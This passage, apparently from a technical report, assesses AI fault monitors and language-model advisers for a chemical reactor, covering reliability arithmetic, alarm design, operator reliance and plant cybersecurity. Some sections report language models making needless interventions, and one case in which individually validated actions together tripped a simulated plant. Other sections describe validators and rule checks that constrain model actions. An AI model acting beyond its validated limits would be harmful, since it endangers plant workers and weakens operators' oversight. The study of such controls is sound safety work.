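Once the trip has failed, the monitor's chance of failing is 28%, not 10%, so it reduces risk by a factor of 3.6 rather than the factor of ten the owner claims.

The plan misses the target by only 12%, so small changes would be enough to meet it. Testing every three years would give 0.0000084 ruptures a year. A better monitor could also bring the calculated rate down to the target, but its PFD would have to fall to about 0.06, which is lower than IEC 61511 allows the owner to claim. Giving the monitor its own transmitters is a better option. If that left only a tenth of the transmitter failures in common, the rate would be about 0.0000047 ruptures a year.

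Separate transmitters can still fail together. Kenexis gives the example of two flow meters whose pressure taps plug at the same time because they carry the same fluid. If power cuts caused a fifth of cooling failures and also shut down the monitor's gateway because it had no backup supply, the monitor's PFD would be at least 0.2, however good its model was.

This calculation may overestimate the joint PFD, because a learned model that also reads the reactor's other temperatures and valve positions might detect that a transmitter has stuck. If the model performed as reliably as usual in half of these cases, the joint PFD would be 0.0076 and the plan would pass. Engineers can test this by taking data from staged cooling failures, freezing the shared reading at its normal value and running the model on the altered data.

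Bridges and colleagues say that LOPA cannot be used when layers are not independent, and that analysts need an event tree or a fault tree instead. A fault tree shows which combinations of failures cause the accident, so the failure of a shared transmitter is counted only once. The calculation above is a very small fault tree. The British guidance allows either this kind of analysis or the simpler option of claiming no risk reduction for the monitor.

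Independent equipment can also fail together because some conditions are hard for all of it to handle. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but much less than if they had failed independently, partly because some inputs were hard for every program. A cooling failure during an unusual start-up might similarly be hard for both the trip and the monitor to detect. However, *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI algorithm could reduce dangerous errors by being different from the conventional channel. A fixed temperature limit and a learned pattern probably share fewer weaknesses than two copies of either, but nobody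 can tell from the design how large that benefit is.

The relief device also needs checking, because the whole calculation depends on its PFD of 0.01. An isolation valve closed by mistake can isolate it from the reactor. Some companies found these valves shut 1% to 4% of the time, even though they were tagged as sealed open. Bridges and colleagues therefore require a PFD of 0.1 for a relief valve with ordinary sealed isolation valves, until audits or better equipment justify a lower figure. At 0.1, the reactor would miss its target by a factor of ten even with yearly trip tests, and the owner should fix that before discussing the monitor.

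### How many demands it takes

Even if the owner buys separate transmitters, the claim that the monitor's PFD is 0.1 needs evidence. The most direct evidence is a record of real cooling failures that the monitor caught in time.

If the PFD is p and demands are independent, the chance of n demands without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the PFD is exactly 0.1, this chance falls below 5% at 29 demands. After 29 demands without a miss, the owner can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the PFD is below 0.1. If each plant has one demand every ten years, 29 demands take 290 plant-years.

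| Misses | Demands to show PFD below 0.1 | Plant-years | Demands to show PFD below 0.01 | Plant-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 290 | 299 | 2,990 |
| 1 | 46 | 460 | 473 | 4,730 |
| 2 | 61 | 610 | 628 | 6,280 |

Good monitors will often fail the test in the first row. A monitor with a PFD of 0.05, half the claimed 0.1, has only a 23% chance of completing 29 demands without a miss. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends planning a test to limit both the chance of passing a bad system and the chance of failing a good one. To give this monitor an 80% chance of passing, while keeping the chance below 5% for a monitor with a PFD of 0.1, the owner would need close to 200 demands and would have to allow some misses.

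After a miss, the supplier will probably retrain the model and want to restart the count. If the miss came on the tenth demand, a fresh run of 29 would finish at demand 39, but keeping the miss in the record means waiting until demand 46. Keeping it is safer here, because retraining might not have fixed the problem and might have caused another.

Routine checks during normal running don't count as demands. A monitor that checks the reactor every 30 seconds makes about a million decisions a year, nearly all of them during normal running. A million correct "normal" results give no information about the PFD, because a monitor that never raises an alarm would get them all right too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a similar problem in a safety monitor for driverless vehicles. It finds that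 failure records that don't distinguish missed dangers from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when analysts try to use the records cautiously.

Successful warnings are also hard to count. If the operator stops the feed and nothing happens, either the warning prevented a runaway or it was false. For vehicles, Salako and Muhammad propose reconstructing from the recorded data what would have happened without the intervention. A heat balance could do this for the reactor if the plant stored the readings from before the feed stopped.

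The demands also have to be independent. Suppose they come in pairs, because a pump often fails again soon after a poor repair, and the monitor responds the same way both times. Then 29 demands provide only as much evidence as about 15 independent ones, and the confidence falls from 95% to 79%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reports that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can seriously mislead an assessor.

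### Littlewood and Strigini's argument

Littlewood and Strigini were concerned with much stricter requirements, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for critical aircraft systems. They asked how much an observer can learn by watching software run without failing. If the observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees no failures for a time t₀, the chance of no failure for a further time t is

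t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for some time without failure, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failure is one half. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, an observer must therefore first see a billion hours without failure, which is more than 100,000 years. An observer who can watch for only a thousand hours, and wants even odds of a million, must already believe strongly that the system is that reliable before starting.

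The claim made for the monitor is much more modest. If software faced a demand every hour, little more than a day of operation could be enough to show a PFD below 0.1. The argument still applies to the reactor because it so rarely places a demand on the monitor. Ten years without a missed cooling failure may mean only that the cooling rarely failed.

95% confidence may not be the right standard, because LOPA uses the chance that the monitor will miss the next demand, not an upper limit on that chance. If the owner starts by assuming that every PFD from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the chance is 1 ÷ (n + 2) after n demands without a miss, so it falls to 0.1 after only eight demands. The owner would still need 80 plant-years to see eight demands, and the result now depends on the starting assumption.

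What an assessor can show about software depends on the system, the evidence available and the confidence required. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having set a fixed limit, such as a PFD of 0.0001, beyond which nobody can prove anything about software, though readers have often credited them with one. The owner of a chemical reactor has three main ways to get more evidence than the reactor's own cooling failures provide.

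### Using what is already known

Bayesian methods combine test results with earlier evidence about the monitor, such as staged faults, known physics and the record of similar systems. In a simple version, the earlier evidence counts as extra demands without a miss. If it counts as nine, the owner needs 20 real demands instead of 29.

The reactor produces only about two real demands in twenty years. For those to be enough, the earlier evidence would have to be worth 27 demands, which would make the assessor 94% confident before the first real demand. The assessor may have good reasons for that confidence, but the claim then depends almost entirely on them, so a reviewer should spend most of the time examining them. The assessor must also avoid counting the same staged tests both as earlier evidence and as demands.

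Results can depend heavily on the starting belief. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many demands software must handle without failure to justify a 99% chance of handling the next 46. Treating every PFD as equally likely gave 4,602. They then kept only the probabilities that this belief gives to three ranges of PFD, and took the worst case within those ranges. This raised the number to between about 39,000 and 47,000. If the assessor can justify only a weaker belief than this, one observed failure can make the claim impossible to support, however many successes follow.

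This caution is appropriate when the monitor's supplier is also the main source of the earlier evidence. A fair approach would be to ask how likely the PFD is to be below 0.1, what reasons support that answer, and what the answer would become under the most pessimistic belief consistent with those reasons.

### Replaying and simulating demands

Engineers can also simulate demands on the safeguard. According to the NRC, America's nuclear regulator, Brookhaven National Laboratory used a test reactor's risk assessment to list the events that would require a digital safety system to act. The laboratory simulated those events and fed the resulting signals to the system. *A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Software Reliability* applies this method to a control system at the Advanced Test Reactor. A chemical plant could draw its scenarios from its HAZOP and simulate 299 cooling failures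 in an afternoon.

Counting the monitor's misses in simulated failures shows how reliable it is only if each type of failure is as common in the tests as in the real plant. Suppose 80% of real cooling failures are pump trips, which the monitor always catches, and 20% are slow blockages, which it always misses. Its true probability of failure on demand (PFD) is then 0.2. But if only 5% of the simulated failures are blockages, the monitor has a 23% chance of passing 29 tests without a miss, and if none are, it is certain to pass.

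The simulated signals must also match real ones in every way that affects the model's output. This is less safe to assume for a learned model than for a simple temperature limit, since a learned model may respond to noise and small correlations that the simulator gets wrong. The poor results that Arweiler and colleagues had on a real column are a reason for caution. Replaying recorded failures avoids this problem, but the plant has few of them, and the model must not have been trained on the ones used.

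Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that cheap computing had made far longer tests possible. They expected doubt to shift to the test equipment and to the method for judging whether each response was correct. For the reactor, that method has to apply the detection deadline, or the resulting PFD will be no use to the operator.

Simulated demands work best for measuring how often the model misses a fault. Operating records show how often the network is down, and drills show how often operators respond in time. The owner can then combine these figures into an estimate for the whole layer, as in the calculation that gave 0.15. This assumes that the model, network and operators fail independently, so the owner still has to look for causes that affect several of them, such as a power cut.

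### Pooling records from several plants

Twenty-nine reactors running for ten years provide 290 plant-years, so a large company or a supplier with many customers could collect the evidence within a decade. Of the three methods, only this one provides more real demands, so the owner should ask for it if the supplier has enough customers.

Pooling assumes that the monitor performs about equally well everywhere. Littlewood and Strigini noted that there was no convincing measure of how similar two software products are, and it is at least as hard to measure the similarity of two reactors with different sensors, controllers and training data. *CUBICS* (2026), which deals with learned components in safety-relevant systems, notes that assessments of autonomous vehicles have begun to let the failure rate vary with conditions instead of assuming a single rate.

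Suppose the monitor has a PFD of 0.02 at 25 plants and 0.4 at five others, where the flow meters are older. The average is 0.083, so the supplier can truthfully claim a pooled PFD of less than 0.1, even though the PFD at the five plants with older meters is four times that limit. The supplier should therefore report results by type of meter, control scheme and model version, even though each group will then contain fewer demands.

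Every plant must also report the monitor's misses, including those that a trip made harmless. If plants report only successes, even an unreliable monitor can easily accumulate 29 demands without a reported miss, so that record is not evidence of reliability.

A plant's own record can at least show that the plant does not belong in the pool. A monitor with a true PFD of 0.1 would miss at least two of its first three demands less than 3% of the time. An owner who sees this should withdraw the credit at once and return the trip to yearly tests, without waiting for the other 26 demands.

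## Alarms, operators and advice from language models

HSE's assumption that an operator fails to respond to one alarm in ten applies to a well-designed alarm system, in which alarms usually mean that something is wrong. A learned model can easily make such a system worse. If nearly all the model's warnings are false, operators get used to clearing them without checking them, and the layer's PFD rises even though the model detects as many faults as before.

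### How many warnings are real

Suppose a model checks for a fault every minute and wrongly reports one in 0.1% of checks. It raises about 1.4 false alarms a day, or 526 a year. If the equipment has one real fault a year and the model catches 95% of such faults, the share of its alarms that are real is

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 526) ≈ 1 in 550

Catching every fault would barely improve the share of alarms that are real, to 1 in 527. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 1 in 56. On the example reactor, which loses cooling once in ten years, only about 1 alarm in 5,500 would be real. If five crews shared the work, each would see about 105 false alarms a year and might wait 50 years for a real one.

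This arithmetic counts every false reading as a separate alarm. In practice, false readings often come in runs. If each run lasted ten minutes and set off only one alarm, there would be about 53 false alarms a year instead of 526. A plant should count how often the model interrupts the operator, not how many readings cross the threshold.

Two hundred such models would raise 288 false alarms a day, or one every five minutes. The two main guides to alarm rates are EEMUA 191, from a British association of equipment users, and the ISA-18.2 standard. Both consider an average of one alarm every ten minutes acceptable for one operator, and one every five minutes about the most an operator can manage. The false alarms alone would reach that maximum, before counting the plant's ordinary alarms. They would also be unevenly spaced, since a cold night might push dozens of models over their thresholds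 together. Both guides put the limit during an upset at about ten alarms in ten minutes, and ISA-18.2 recommends that operators spend less than 1% of their time above that rate.

A single model would raise alarms at only 1% of the acceptable rate, so a plant could stay well within the limits in both guides even if 549 of every 550 alarms from that model were false. But under both guides, every alarm should also require a response from the operator, and very few of this model's alarms would require one.

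### What it costs to have fewer alarms

The simplest remedy is to require several abnormal results in a row before raising an alarm. If false results were independent, three in a row would occur once in a billion checks, or about once in 1,900 years. But if each false result had an even chance of being followed by another, the same 0.1% of readings would form about 263 runs a year. A quarter of those would reach three, causing about 66 false alarms a year, still far fewer than 526.

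Requiring three detections in a row delays the warning, especially for faults that the model detects only intermittently. If each check has a 95% chance of detecting a fault, three detections in a row take 3.3 minutes on average. If each check has a 50% chance, they take 14 minutes on average, by which time the example reactor could have run away. That reactor needs a warning within three minutes, and the rule would provide one in time for 86% of faults at the 95% detection rate but only 13% at the 50% rate.

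Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, used a three-in-a-row rule on a simulated plant with a reactor and a distillation column. The rule took one to two minutes to confirm a stopped pump, a loss of condenser cooling and a faulty pressure sensor. It took 8.5 minutes to confirm that a vent valve was gradually losing capacity, mainly because the pressure was slow to change. That delay was harmless, since a similar valve fault took almost three hours to stop the plant. The stopped pump normally returned liquid to the top of the column. Without it, the plant could stop in about seven minutes, so a two-minute delay used more than a quarter of the available time.

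Another remedy is to group related alarms. A failing cooling pump might trigger warnings from separate models for vibration, water flow and jacket temperature, and the control room could show all three as one "cooling abnormal" alarm. But if a false vibration warning has kept that alarm on since the morning, a real loss of flow in the afternoon may change nothing on the screen. The alarm should sound again when a warning from another model is added to the group, although this brings back some of the interruptions that grouping removed.

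Ranking alarms by importance can help without removing any. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of support for 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, running a simulated formaldehyde plant. When there were few alarms, prioritising them made little difference. In an alarm flood, the group with prioritised alarms let the reactor overheat less often than the group without (p = 0.034), although both groups had about the same number of alarms. This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because there were about 30 comparisons between these two groups, and one or two would probably have a p-value that low by chance.

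Amazu and colleagues also report longer response times with prioritised alarms, which they treat as a drawback, but this result doesn't show that prioritising alarms slows operators down. In the flood scenario, they measured the time of the last relevant action before the temperature spiked, so a longer time could mean that participants kept the reactor under control for longer.

The plant can also send warnings to maintenance engineers instead of the control room. This suits pump wear, which leaves days to act, but not a cooling failure, which can't wait for an engineer to read the warning the next morning. A slow fault can speed up over a weekend, so the system needs a rule for when to move a warning to the control room. Rerouting also doesn't reduce the number of false alarms. At five minutes each, checking the 288 daily false alarms from 200 models would take an engineer 24 hours a day.

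For the reactor, it makes sense to send pump-wear warnings to engineers and keep one control-room alarm for failing cooling. That alarm would use a short confirmation rule tested on staged faults.

### Operators who use an automated aid

Operators may also stop checking an aid because it is usually right. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared people who ran the formaldehyde simulator with and without an AI adviser. The adviser detected the problem, showed the relevant procedure and suggested a control setting. It did the same job as many proposed language-model advisers, though it was not a language model itself.

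People with the adviser reacted sooner, had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. But they scored lower on questionnaires about situational awareness (how well they understood what the plant was doing). Both groups recovered the plant about equally well, but overall performance was better without the adviser. Eye-tracking showed that people with the adviser looked more at its suggestion than at the written procedure.

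This comparison conflicts with the paper's abstract, which says that the adviser increased awareness. That claim may be based on a finding within the AI group, where people who accepted the advice more often also had higher awareness scores. The advice may have helped them understand the plant, or people who already understood it may have seen that the advice was good. The study had only 47 participants, and its analysis was exploratory.

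Abbas and colleagues also treated the suggested settings as ideal, so their experiment can't show how often operators would follow a bad one. A plant should test how often this happens before relying on operators to catch the adviser's mistakes.

An example from criminal justice suggests that having a person confirm each of a system's outputs may change very few of them. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes a tool that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Its users agreed with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of the people it predicted would reoffend did so. Most of the answers they accepted may still have been right, because the tool may have made many correct low-risk predictions.

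Operators at a chemical plant would get little practice at rejecting bad advice. Suppose a language model makes one recommendation a month and is right 95% of the time. With five crews, each would see a wrong recommendation about once in eight years. Training drills should therefore include plausible but wrong advice, and staff should record whether the operator catches it and how long that takes.

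Operators may also lose the skill they need to catch an error. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" describes how automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators in practice but leaves them the hardest situations. ITEA's *RESOPS*, a research project on industrial operations, starts from the same concern that operators of automated plants lack recent hands-on experience when a rare emergency occurs. HSE Review's *UK examines AI in workplace safety* reports that a document released by HSE lists over-reliance and loss of skill among the risks of AI. None of these sources measures how much skill chemical plant operators lose, or how quickly. A plant could measure the loss by having crews handle the same simulated upset before the adviser is installed and, without its help, each year afterwards.

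Experienced operators in a realistic control room would provide better evidence than students. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes such a study for power grids, in a replica control room with 16 operator consoles. The study tested one person at a time because of COVID restrictions, so it could not examine how a crew checks advice together.

The British ThinkSHARP project is studying how AI changes people's thinking in process industries and critical infrastructure. Emlyn Square ran the project's anonymous survey, which closed on 17 April 2026, and invited respondents to register for interviews (HSE, 2026). No results appear to have been published by early December. The survey may show what engineers use AI for and how much they trust it, but measuring how often they accept a wrong answer will require an experiment.

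### Language models that advise or act

Language models can read alarms, trends and procedures together and suggest a cause and a response in plain language. National cyber agencies advise against using them to make safety decisions, but researchers have begun testing how well they handle faults in simulated plants.

In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) gave language models limited control of the Tennessee Eastman plant. A model could change nine set points, switch on ready-made control functions, run one of four approved procedures, shut the plant down or do nothing. It could not move a valve directly. Software checked each proposal against fixed limits and then, for most kinds of action, simulated the next six hours to see whether the action would make a trip more likely.

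The study used 13 scenarios, each run three times for 48 simulated hours. In five, the right response was to do nothing because the basic controllers were sufficient on their own. The table compares four model set-ups with conventional alternatives, including a supervisor that followed nine fixed rules.

| Supervisor | Trips in 39 runs | Needless interventions in 15 runs | Average production (m³) |
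|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control only | 15 | 0 | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 0 | 0 | 1,123 |
| Nine fixed rules | 0 | 4 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high effort | 0 | 9 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low effort | 1 | 7 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 12 | 1,058 |

Across the four set-ups, the plant tripped in 3 of 156 runs, and the set-ups intervened needlessly in 40 of 60. They did far better than basic control, but full conventional control avoided every trip and produced more. Plants sometimes run without the extra functions of full conventional control, for example when an analyser is out of service. A supervisor that can switch those functions back on is then useful, although the nine fixed rules could do this too.

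The language models were much better at diagnosis than the fixed rules. The rules ended with the right cause in 3 of 39 runs, while Claude Sonnet-5 at high effort did so in 26. It reached a correct diagnosis and kept it in 22 runs. Its first diagnosis was right in only 10, so an operator who acted on it would have been misled about three times in four.

One of the trips began with a disturbance that would have corrected itself. GLM-5.2 diagnosed a compound fault while the reactor pressure was still near normal and took five actions in less than six hours. The validator checked each action separately and passed all five, but together they drained a downstream vessel and tripped the plant about seven hours after the last one. In the other two runs that ended in a trip, every action the model carried out had also passed validation. Alhazmi says the validator rejected nothing in the three runs,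 but elsewhere counts two rejections in one of them.

For the high-effort Claude set-up, removing the validator did not change the number of trips or which runs avoided them. The validator's simulation also started from the plant's exact state and was given the disturbance. No real plant could provide this information, so a real validator would probably make more mistakes.

A small change to the summary that the model received mattered more. In one scenario, the plant had to switch to a different grade of product. The summary included the target and the measurement, but the model took no action in any of three runs, leaving the grade 13.6 percentage points off target. When the summary also included the difference between the two, the model acted every time and the error fell to 0.2 points. A plant that uses a language model should therefore review changes to the summary as carefully as changes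 to the model.

Enforcing a rule against needless action could prevent some of the harm, but it would give operators more work. In a small pilot on four scenarios, a cautious version of such a rule cut the share of time the model ran the plant without an operator from 100% to 41%.

### Checking the proposed action

A correct diagnosis does not make the proposed action safe. A model might recognise that the reactor is losing cooling and still suggest something that breaks a procedure, relies on a faulty flow reading or comes too late. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, therefore propose judging the action separately. Their software checks in turn whether

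- the proposal is complete and refers to real equipment,
- valid plant data support it,
- it addresses the relevant hazard,
- the model has the authority to propose it and follows the procedures,
- its predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

An action must pass every check, however good the explanation or diagnosis. Waiting, checking a reading or calling a person can all be correct answers. The design is sensible, but it depends on engineers having written the right rules for the plant. The first release covers a cooled reactor and a distillation column, and includes no scores for language models.

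Vyas and Mercangöz, who also worked on ADMITBench, tested a version of these checks on their simulated plant. Their language models could change set points and the feed rate, start a standby pump or request actions such as emergency cooling, but could not bypass the plant's 11 safety functions. Without a language model, the plant stopped in 18 of 20 fault scenarios. The table shows in how many scenarios the plant stopped with each model and kind of check. "Rules" means the first four ADMITBench checks.

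| Language model | No check | Second call to the same model | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions after new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Every combination did better than leaving the plant alone, but no kind of check was best for every model. Asking a language model to judge its own proposal made the results worse in two of the five rows, perhaps because both calls made the same mistake. The rules helped Llama most. With them, it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes in four single-pump failures where it had previously done nothing. This gain may have come from the required form and the rejection messages prompting Llama to act, rather than from blocking bad actions.

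In another scenario, the drum that collects liquid from the top of the column was leaking. GPT-5 nano, with no check on its actions, lowered the drum's target level, which drew out even more liquid. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes when nobody intervened. With the simulation check, the model reduced the feed and kept the plant running until the leak ended.

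In a separate test, the rules blocked only 12 of 20 deliberately improper proposals. In four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, the researchers found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits, so the right response was to call for help. A benchmark that rewards only continued production could lead developers to discourage that response.

These results come from one run per scenario. All four models are small, so stronger ones might do better. The simulation check used an exact copy of the plant. The researchers also stopped the simulated clock while the software was deciding. Decisions took between 8 seconds and almost seven minutes on average, depending on the combination. The slowest combination would have used up nearly all the time available after the column's pump stopped.

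Much of the benefit came from starting standby pumps, which ordinary automation can do when a pump fails. The study compares its language models only against no intervention, so it doesn't show how much they would add to a simple rule that starts the standby pump. An owner should make that comparison first. On the example reactor, a language model might help an operator find the right procedure or list possible causes, but stopping the feed should not have to wait for its answer.

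### Whether explanations help

A supplier may offer to explain each warning so that operators can judge it for themselves. In *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues applied two common explanation methods to a neural network that identifies faults in the Tennessee Eastman plant. Both methods score each sensor reading by how much it contributed to the network's decision.

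One method, SHAP, measures how much the model's output changes when a reading is added to different combinations of the others. Suppose a model scores a cooling fault at 0.1 on normal readings, 0.3 when only the water flow is abnormal, 0.2 when only the temperature is abnormal, and 0.9 when both are. The abnormal flow raises the score by 0.2 when the temperature is normal and by 0.7 when it is abnormal, so the flow's contribution is the average, 0.45. The temperature's contribution, calculated the same way, is 0.35, and the two add up to the total rise of 0.8.

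The other method, integrated gradients, gradually changes all the readings from reference values to their current values and adds up how strongly the output responds to each reading along the way.

For a fault in which the reactor's cooling-water temperature varied, both methods gave the highest scores to the reactor temperature and the cooling-water flow setting, which would send an operator to the right part of the plant. The methods gave conflicting results for four of the 20 faults. In one of these, where the composition of a feed varied, integrated gradients gave high scores to the reactor's cooling water, while SHAP gave them to the compressor's power and the separator's cooling water. The network identified this fault with 99% accuracy, yet neither method's highest-scoring readings included the feed. No sensor measures that feed's composition directly, so the methods could only highlight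 its effects elsewhere.

Gravanis and colleagues consider SHAP more informative here because the readings it selected had moved further from normal. This is reasonable, but they already knew the cause and judged for themselves whether each explanation made sense. They did not test whether the explanations helped operators find the fault faster or notice when the network was wrong.

An explanation can describe the model correctly and still be wrong about the plant. If a stuck cooling-water flow meter causes a false alarm, the explanation method should give that meter a high score, since its reading did cause the alarm. An operator could easily take that score as confirmation that the cooling water has failed. Explanations written by a language model are harder to check, because they may sound convincing without describing how the model reached its answer.

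Engineers can check whether an explanation describes the model correctly by returning the reading it scores highest to its normal value and seeing whether the fault score falls. They can separately test whether the explanation helps operators find the cause by staging faults in the plant or a training simulator, mixing in some false alarms, and comparing how well operators do with and without it.

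On the reactor, the display could show which reading contributed most to a warning, how old that reading is, and which separate instrument to check it against. If the two disagree and there are only minutes left, the operator should stop the feed and investigate afterwards.

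## Securing the connections

When the monitor warns that the reactor's cooling is failing, the operator has to trust that the readings came from the reactor and that nobody altered them on the way. This was easier when a flow reading travelled only from the meter to a screen in the same building. A monitor may send that reading through a radio gateway and a historian to a supplier's cloud service, and the supplier may want remote access to update the model or fix a fault. Some equipment with built-in AI may not work without an internet connection, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies. The agencies use "operational technology" to mean computers that control physical equipment.

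The copied data are a risk too. Years of records showing how fast the reactor heats up when the water stops would help someone plan an attack on it, even if the supplier has no access to the plant.

### Levels and zones

Engineers usually draw a plant's networks as a stack of levels, called the Purdue model.

| Level | What it contains | On the example reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and pumps | The cooling-water flow meter |
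| 1 | Controllers | The controller that opens the cooling valve |
| 2 | Supervision of one unit | The operator's screen and alarms |
| 3 | Site-wide systems | The historian |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Email, planning and the link to the supplier |

If firewalls separate the levels, an intruder who gets into the office email still has to get through several firewalls to reach a valve. But a monitor can easily bypass them, for example through a gateway that sends readings from level 0 straight to the supplier over the mobile phone network. The plant's security staff may not know that the gateway exists.

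IEC 62443, the main series of international standards on the security of industrial control systems, takes a more flexible approach. The owner groups equipment with similar security needs into zones, lists every connection between zones (a "conduit"), and assesses the risk of each. Safety equipment should have its own zone, and wireless devices normally should too. The owner then gives each zone a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against accidents and casual misuse, and level 4 against skilled attackers with extensive resources.

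These security levels are easy to confuse with SILs. A SIL 2 trip has a stated probability of failure, but a security level describes the attacker that a zone should withstand. An analyst can't use it in a PFD calculation because it doesn't give the chance that an attack will succeed.

### Three ways to get the data out

The designs below differ mainly in what an intruder could do after breaking into the supplier's systems.

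| Design | How the data move | Worst result for the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| One-way export | The plant sends data out, and nothing can return by that link | The intruder hides or invents a warning |
| Brokered buffer zone | The plant and the supplier each connect to a server between them, never to each other | The same, or a bad model update or file enters the plant |
| Two-way access | The supplier can log in to systems inside the plant | The intruder changes set points or alarm limits while the monitor shows normal operation |

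With one-way export, the plant is as safe as it was without the monitor, as long as nobody relies on the warnings. With two-way access, an intruder might cause the loss of cooling as well as hide it. The buffer zone is a reasonable compromise if the model needs regular updates, but its safety depends on what the plant accepts from the server. A number for a display is fairly harmless, but a new set point should have to stay within a fixed limit and get an operator's approval.

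The NAMUR Open Architecture is a well-known example of one-way export. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, designed it to send monitoring data over a second channel without affecting the existing control system, so old plants can add it without replacing their controls. A security gateway sits between the control system and the monitoring side. Process Worldwide's *New Namur Recommendation* explains that the gateway must let data out without compromising the security of the core controls. The trade magazine cpp compares the channel to a data diode because data can leave through it but nobody can use it to reach the process.

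cpp calls this diode "symbolic", and a buyer should ask what the supplier has actually installed. A firewall rule can enforce one-way traffic until somebody changes the rule. Hardware is harder to undo. Carrasco Velilla, in a project at a Spanish university, built a NAMUR-style link around an optical diode, in which a light source on one side signals to a detector on the other. Since the detector can't send light back, no software error can reverse the flow. NAMUR's recommendations also include one on verifying requests that come back from the monitoring side, so a system that follows the architecture is not necessarily one-way.

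A true one-way link can't confirm that a message arrived, so the sender doesn't know when to resend it. Numbering the messages lets the receiver detect gaps and mark old readings as stale. The model's warnings also need a way to reach the operator. For a reactor that can run away in ten minutes, the simplest arrangement is to run the model on an on-site server outside the one-way link, with its own screen and alarm in the control room. The second screen is a nuisance for operators, but it is safer than opening a route back into the control system.

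### The attack on a safety system

If an intruder changes the reactor's set points, the trip should still shut the feed valve. In 2017, attackers reached the SIS, which performs this job, at a Saudi petrochemical plant (MITRE, *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, 2022). According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), they moved through the plant's business and control networks to the SIS and installed malware, now called Triton, that gave them complete remote control of it. They could have left the plant without its automatic shutdown in an emergency. The FBI considers this the first attack designed to allow physical damage and loss of life by disabling a plant's automatic shutdown.

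In August 2017, several of the safety controllers detected an anomaly and the plant shut down safely. Investigators then found the malware. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* says that the safety system behaved as it was supposed to and that multiple security lapses had made the breach possible. But the FBI traces the anomaly to bugs in the attackers' software. The owner was at least partly lucky, because better-written malware might have stayed hidden until the plant needed an emergency shutdown.

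The attackers later broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded. Schneider Electric, which made the controller, released a corrected version in June 2018, but nearly four years later the FBI warned that vulnerable older versions were still in use. The United States attributed the attack to a Russian government research institute and charged one of its employees.

The FBI's advice applies to most makes of safety system. Owners should keep the system on an isolated network, lock its controllers in cabinets, and never connect its engineering computers to any other network. Any application that needs data from the safety system should get it through a one-way gateway. A monitor is one such application, because the trip's temperature and flow readings would be useful to its model.

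An attack like this also undermines the reactor's reliability calculation, which assumed that the trip and the relief device fail independently. An attacker who stopped the cooling and disabled the trip would leave only the relief device, which fails one time in a hundred. If such an attack succeeded once in 1,000 years, it would cause 0.00001 ruptures a year and use up the owner's entire risk target. Nobody can measure how often such attacks would succeed, so the owner should ensure at least one layer, such as a relief valve or bursting disc, has no software to attack.

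### What nine cyber agencies advise

The joint guidance of December 2025 comes from agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It has four principles, which ask owners to:

- understand the risks of AI and train staff in them,
- consider whether the plant needs AI at all, and protect the data it uses,
- set up clear responsibilities and thorough testing,
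- build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

CISA and its partners prefer that plants push data out or use a broker, and warn against giving an AI system permanent inbound access. The US National Security Agency's summary (NSA (2025)) is slightly softer, recommending a separate AI system "where appropriate". Owners should also ask suppliers where the model runs, whether it can work on site without the internet, and how to switch its AI features off. Asking suppliers to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice could also help owners learn about misses at other plants.

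The agencies also want every process that uses AI to be able to return to ordinary automation or manual operation, with thresholds for when to switch. This is simple for the reactor if the monitor only adds a warning. If the plant inspects its pumps less often because of the monitor, the fallback plan has to restore the old inspection schedule, and the plant needs enough trained people to carry it out.

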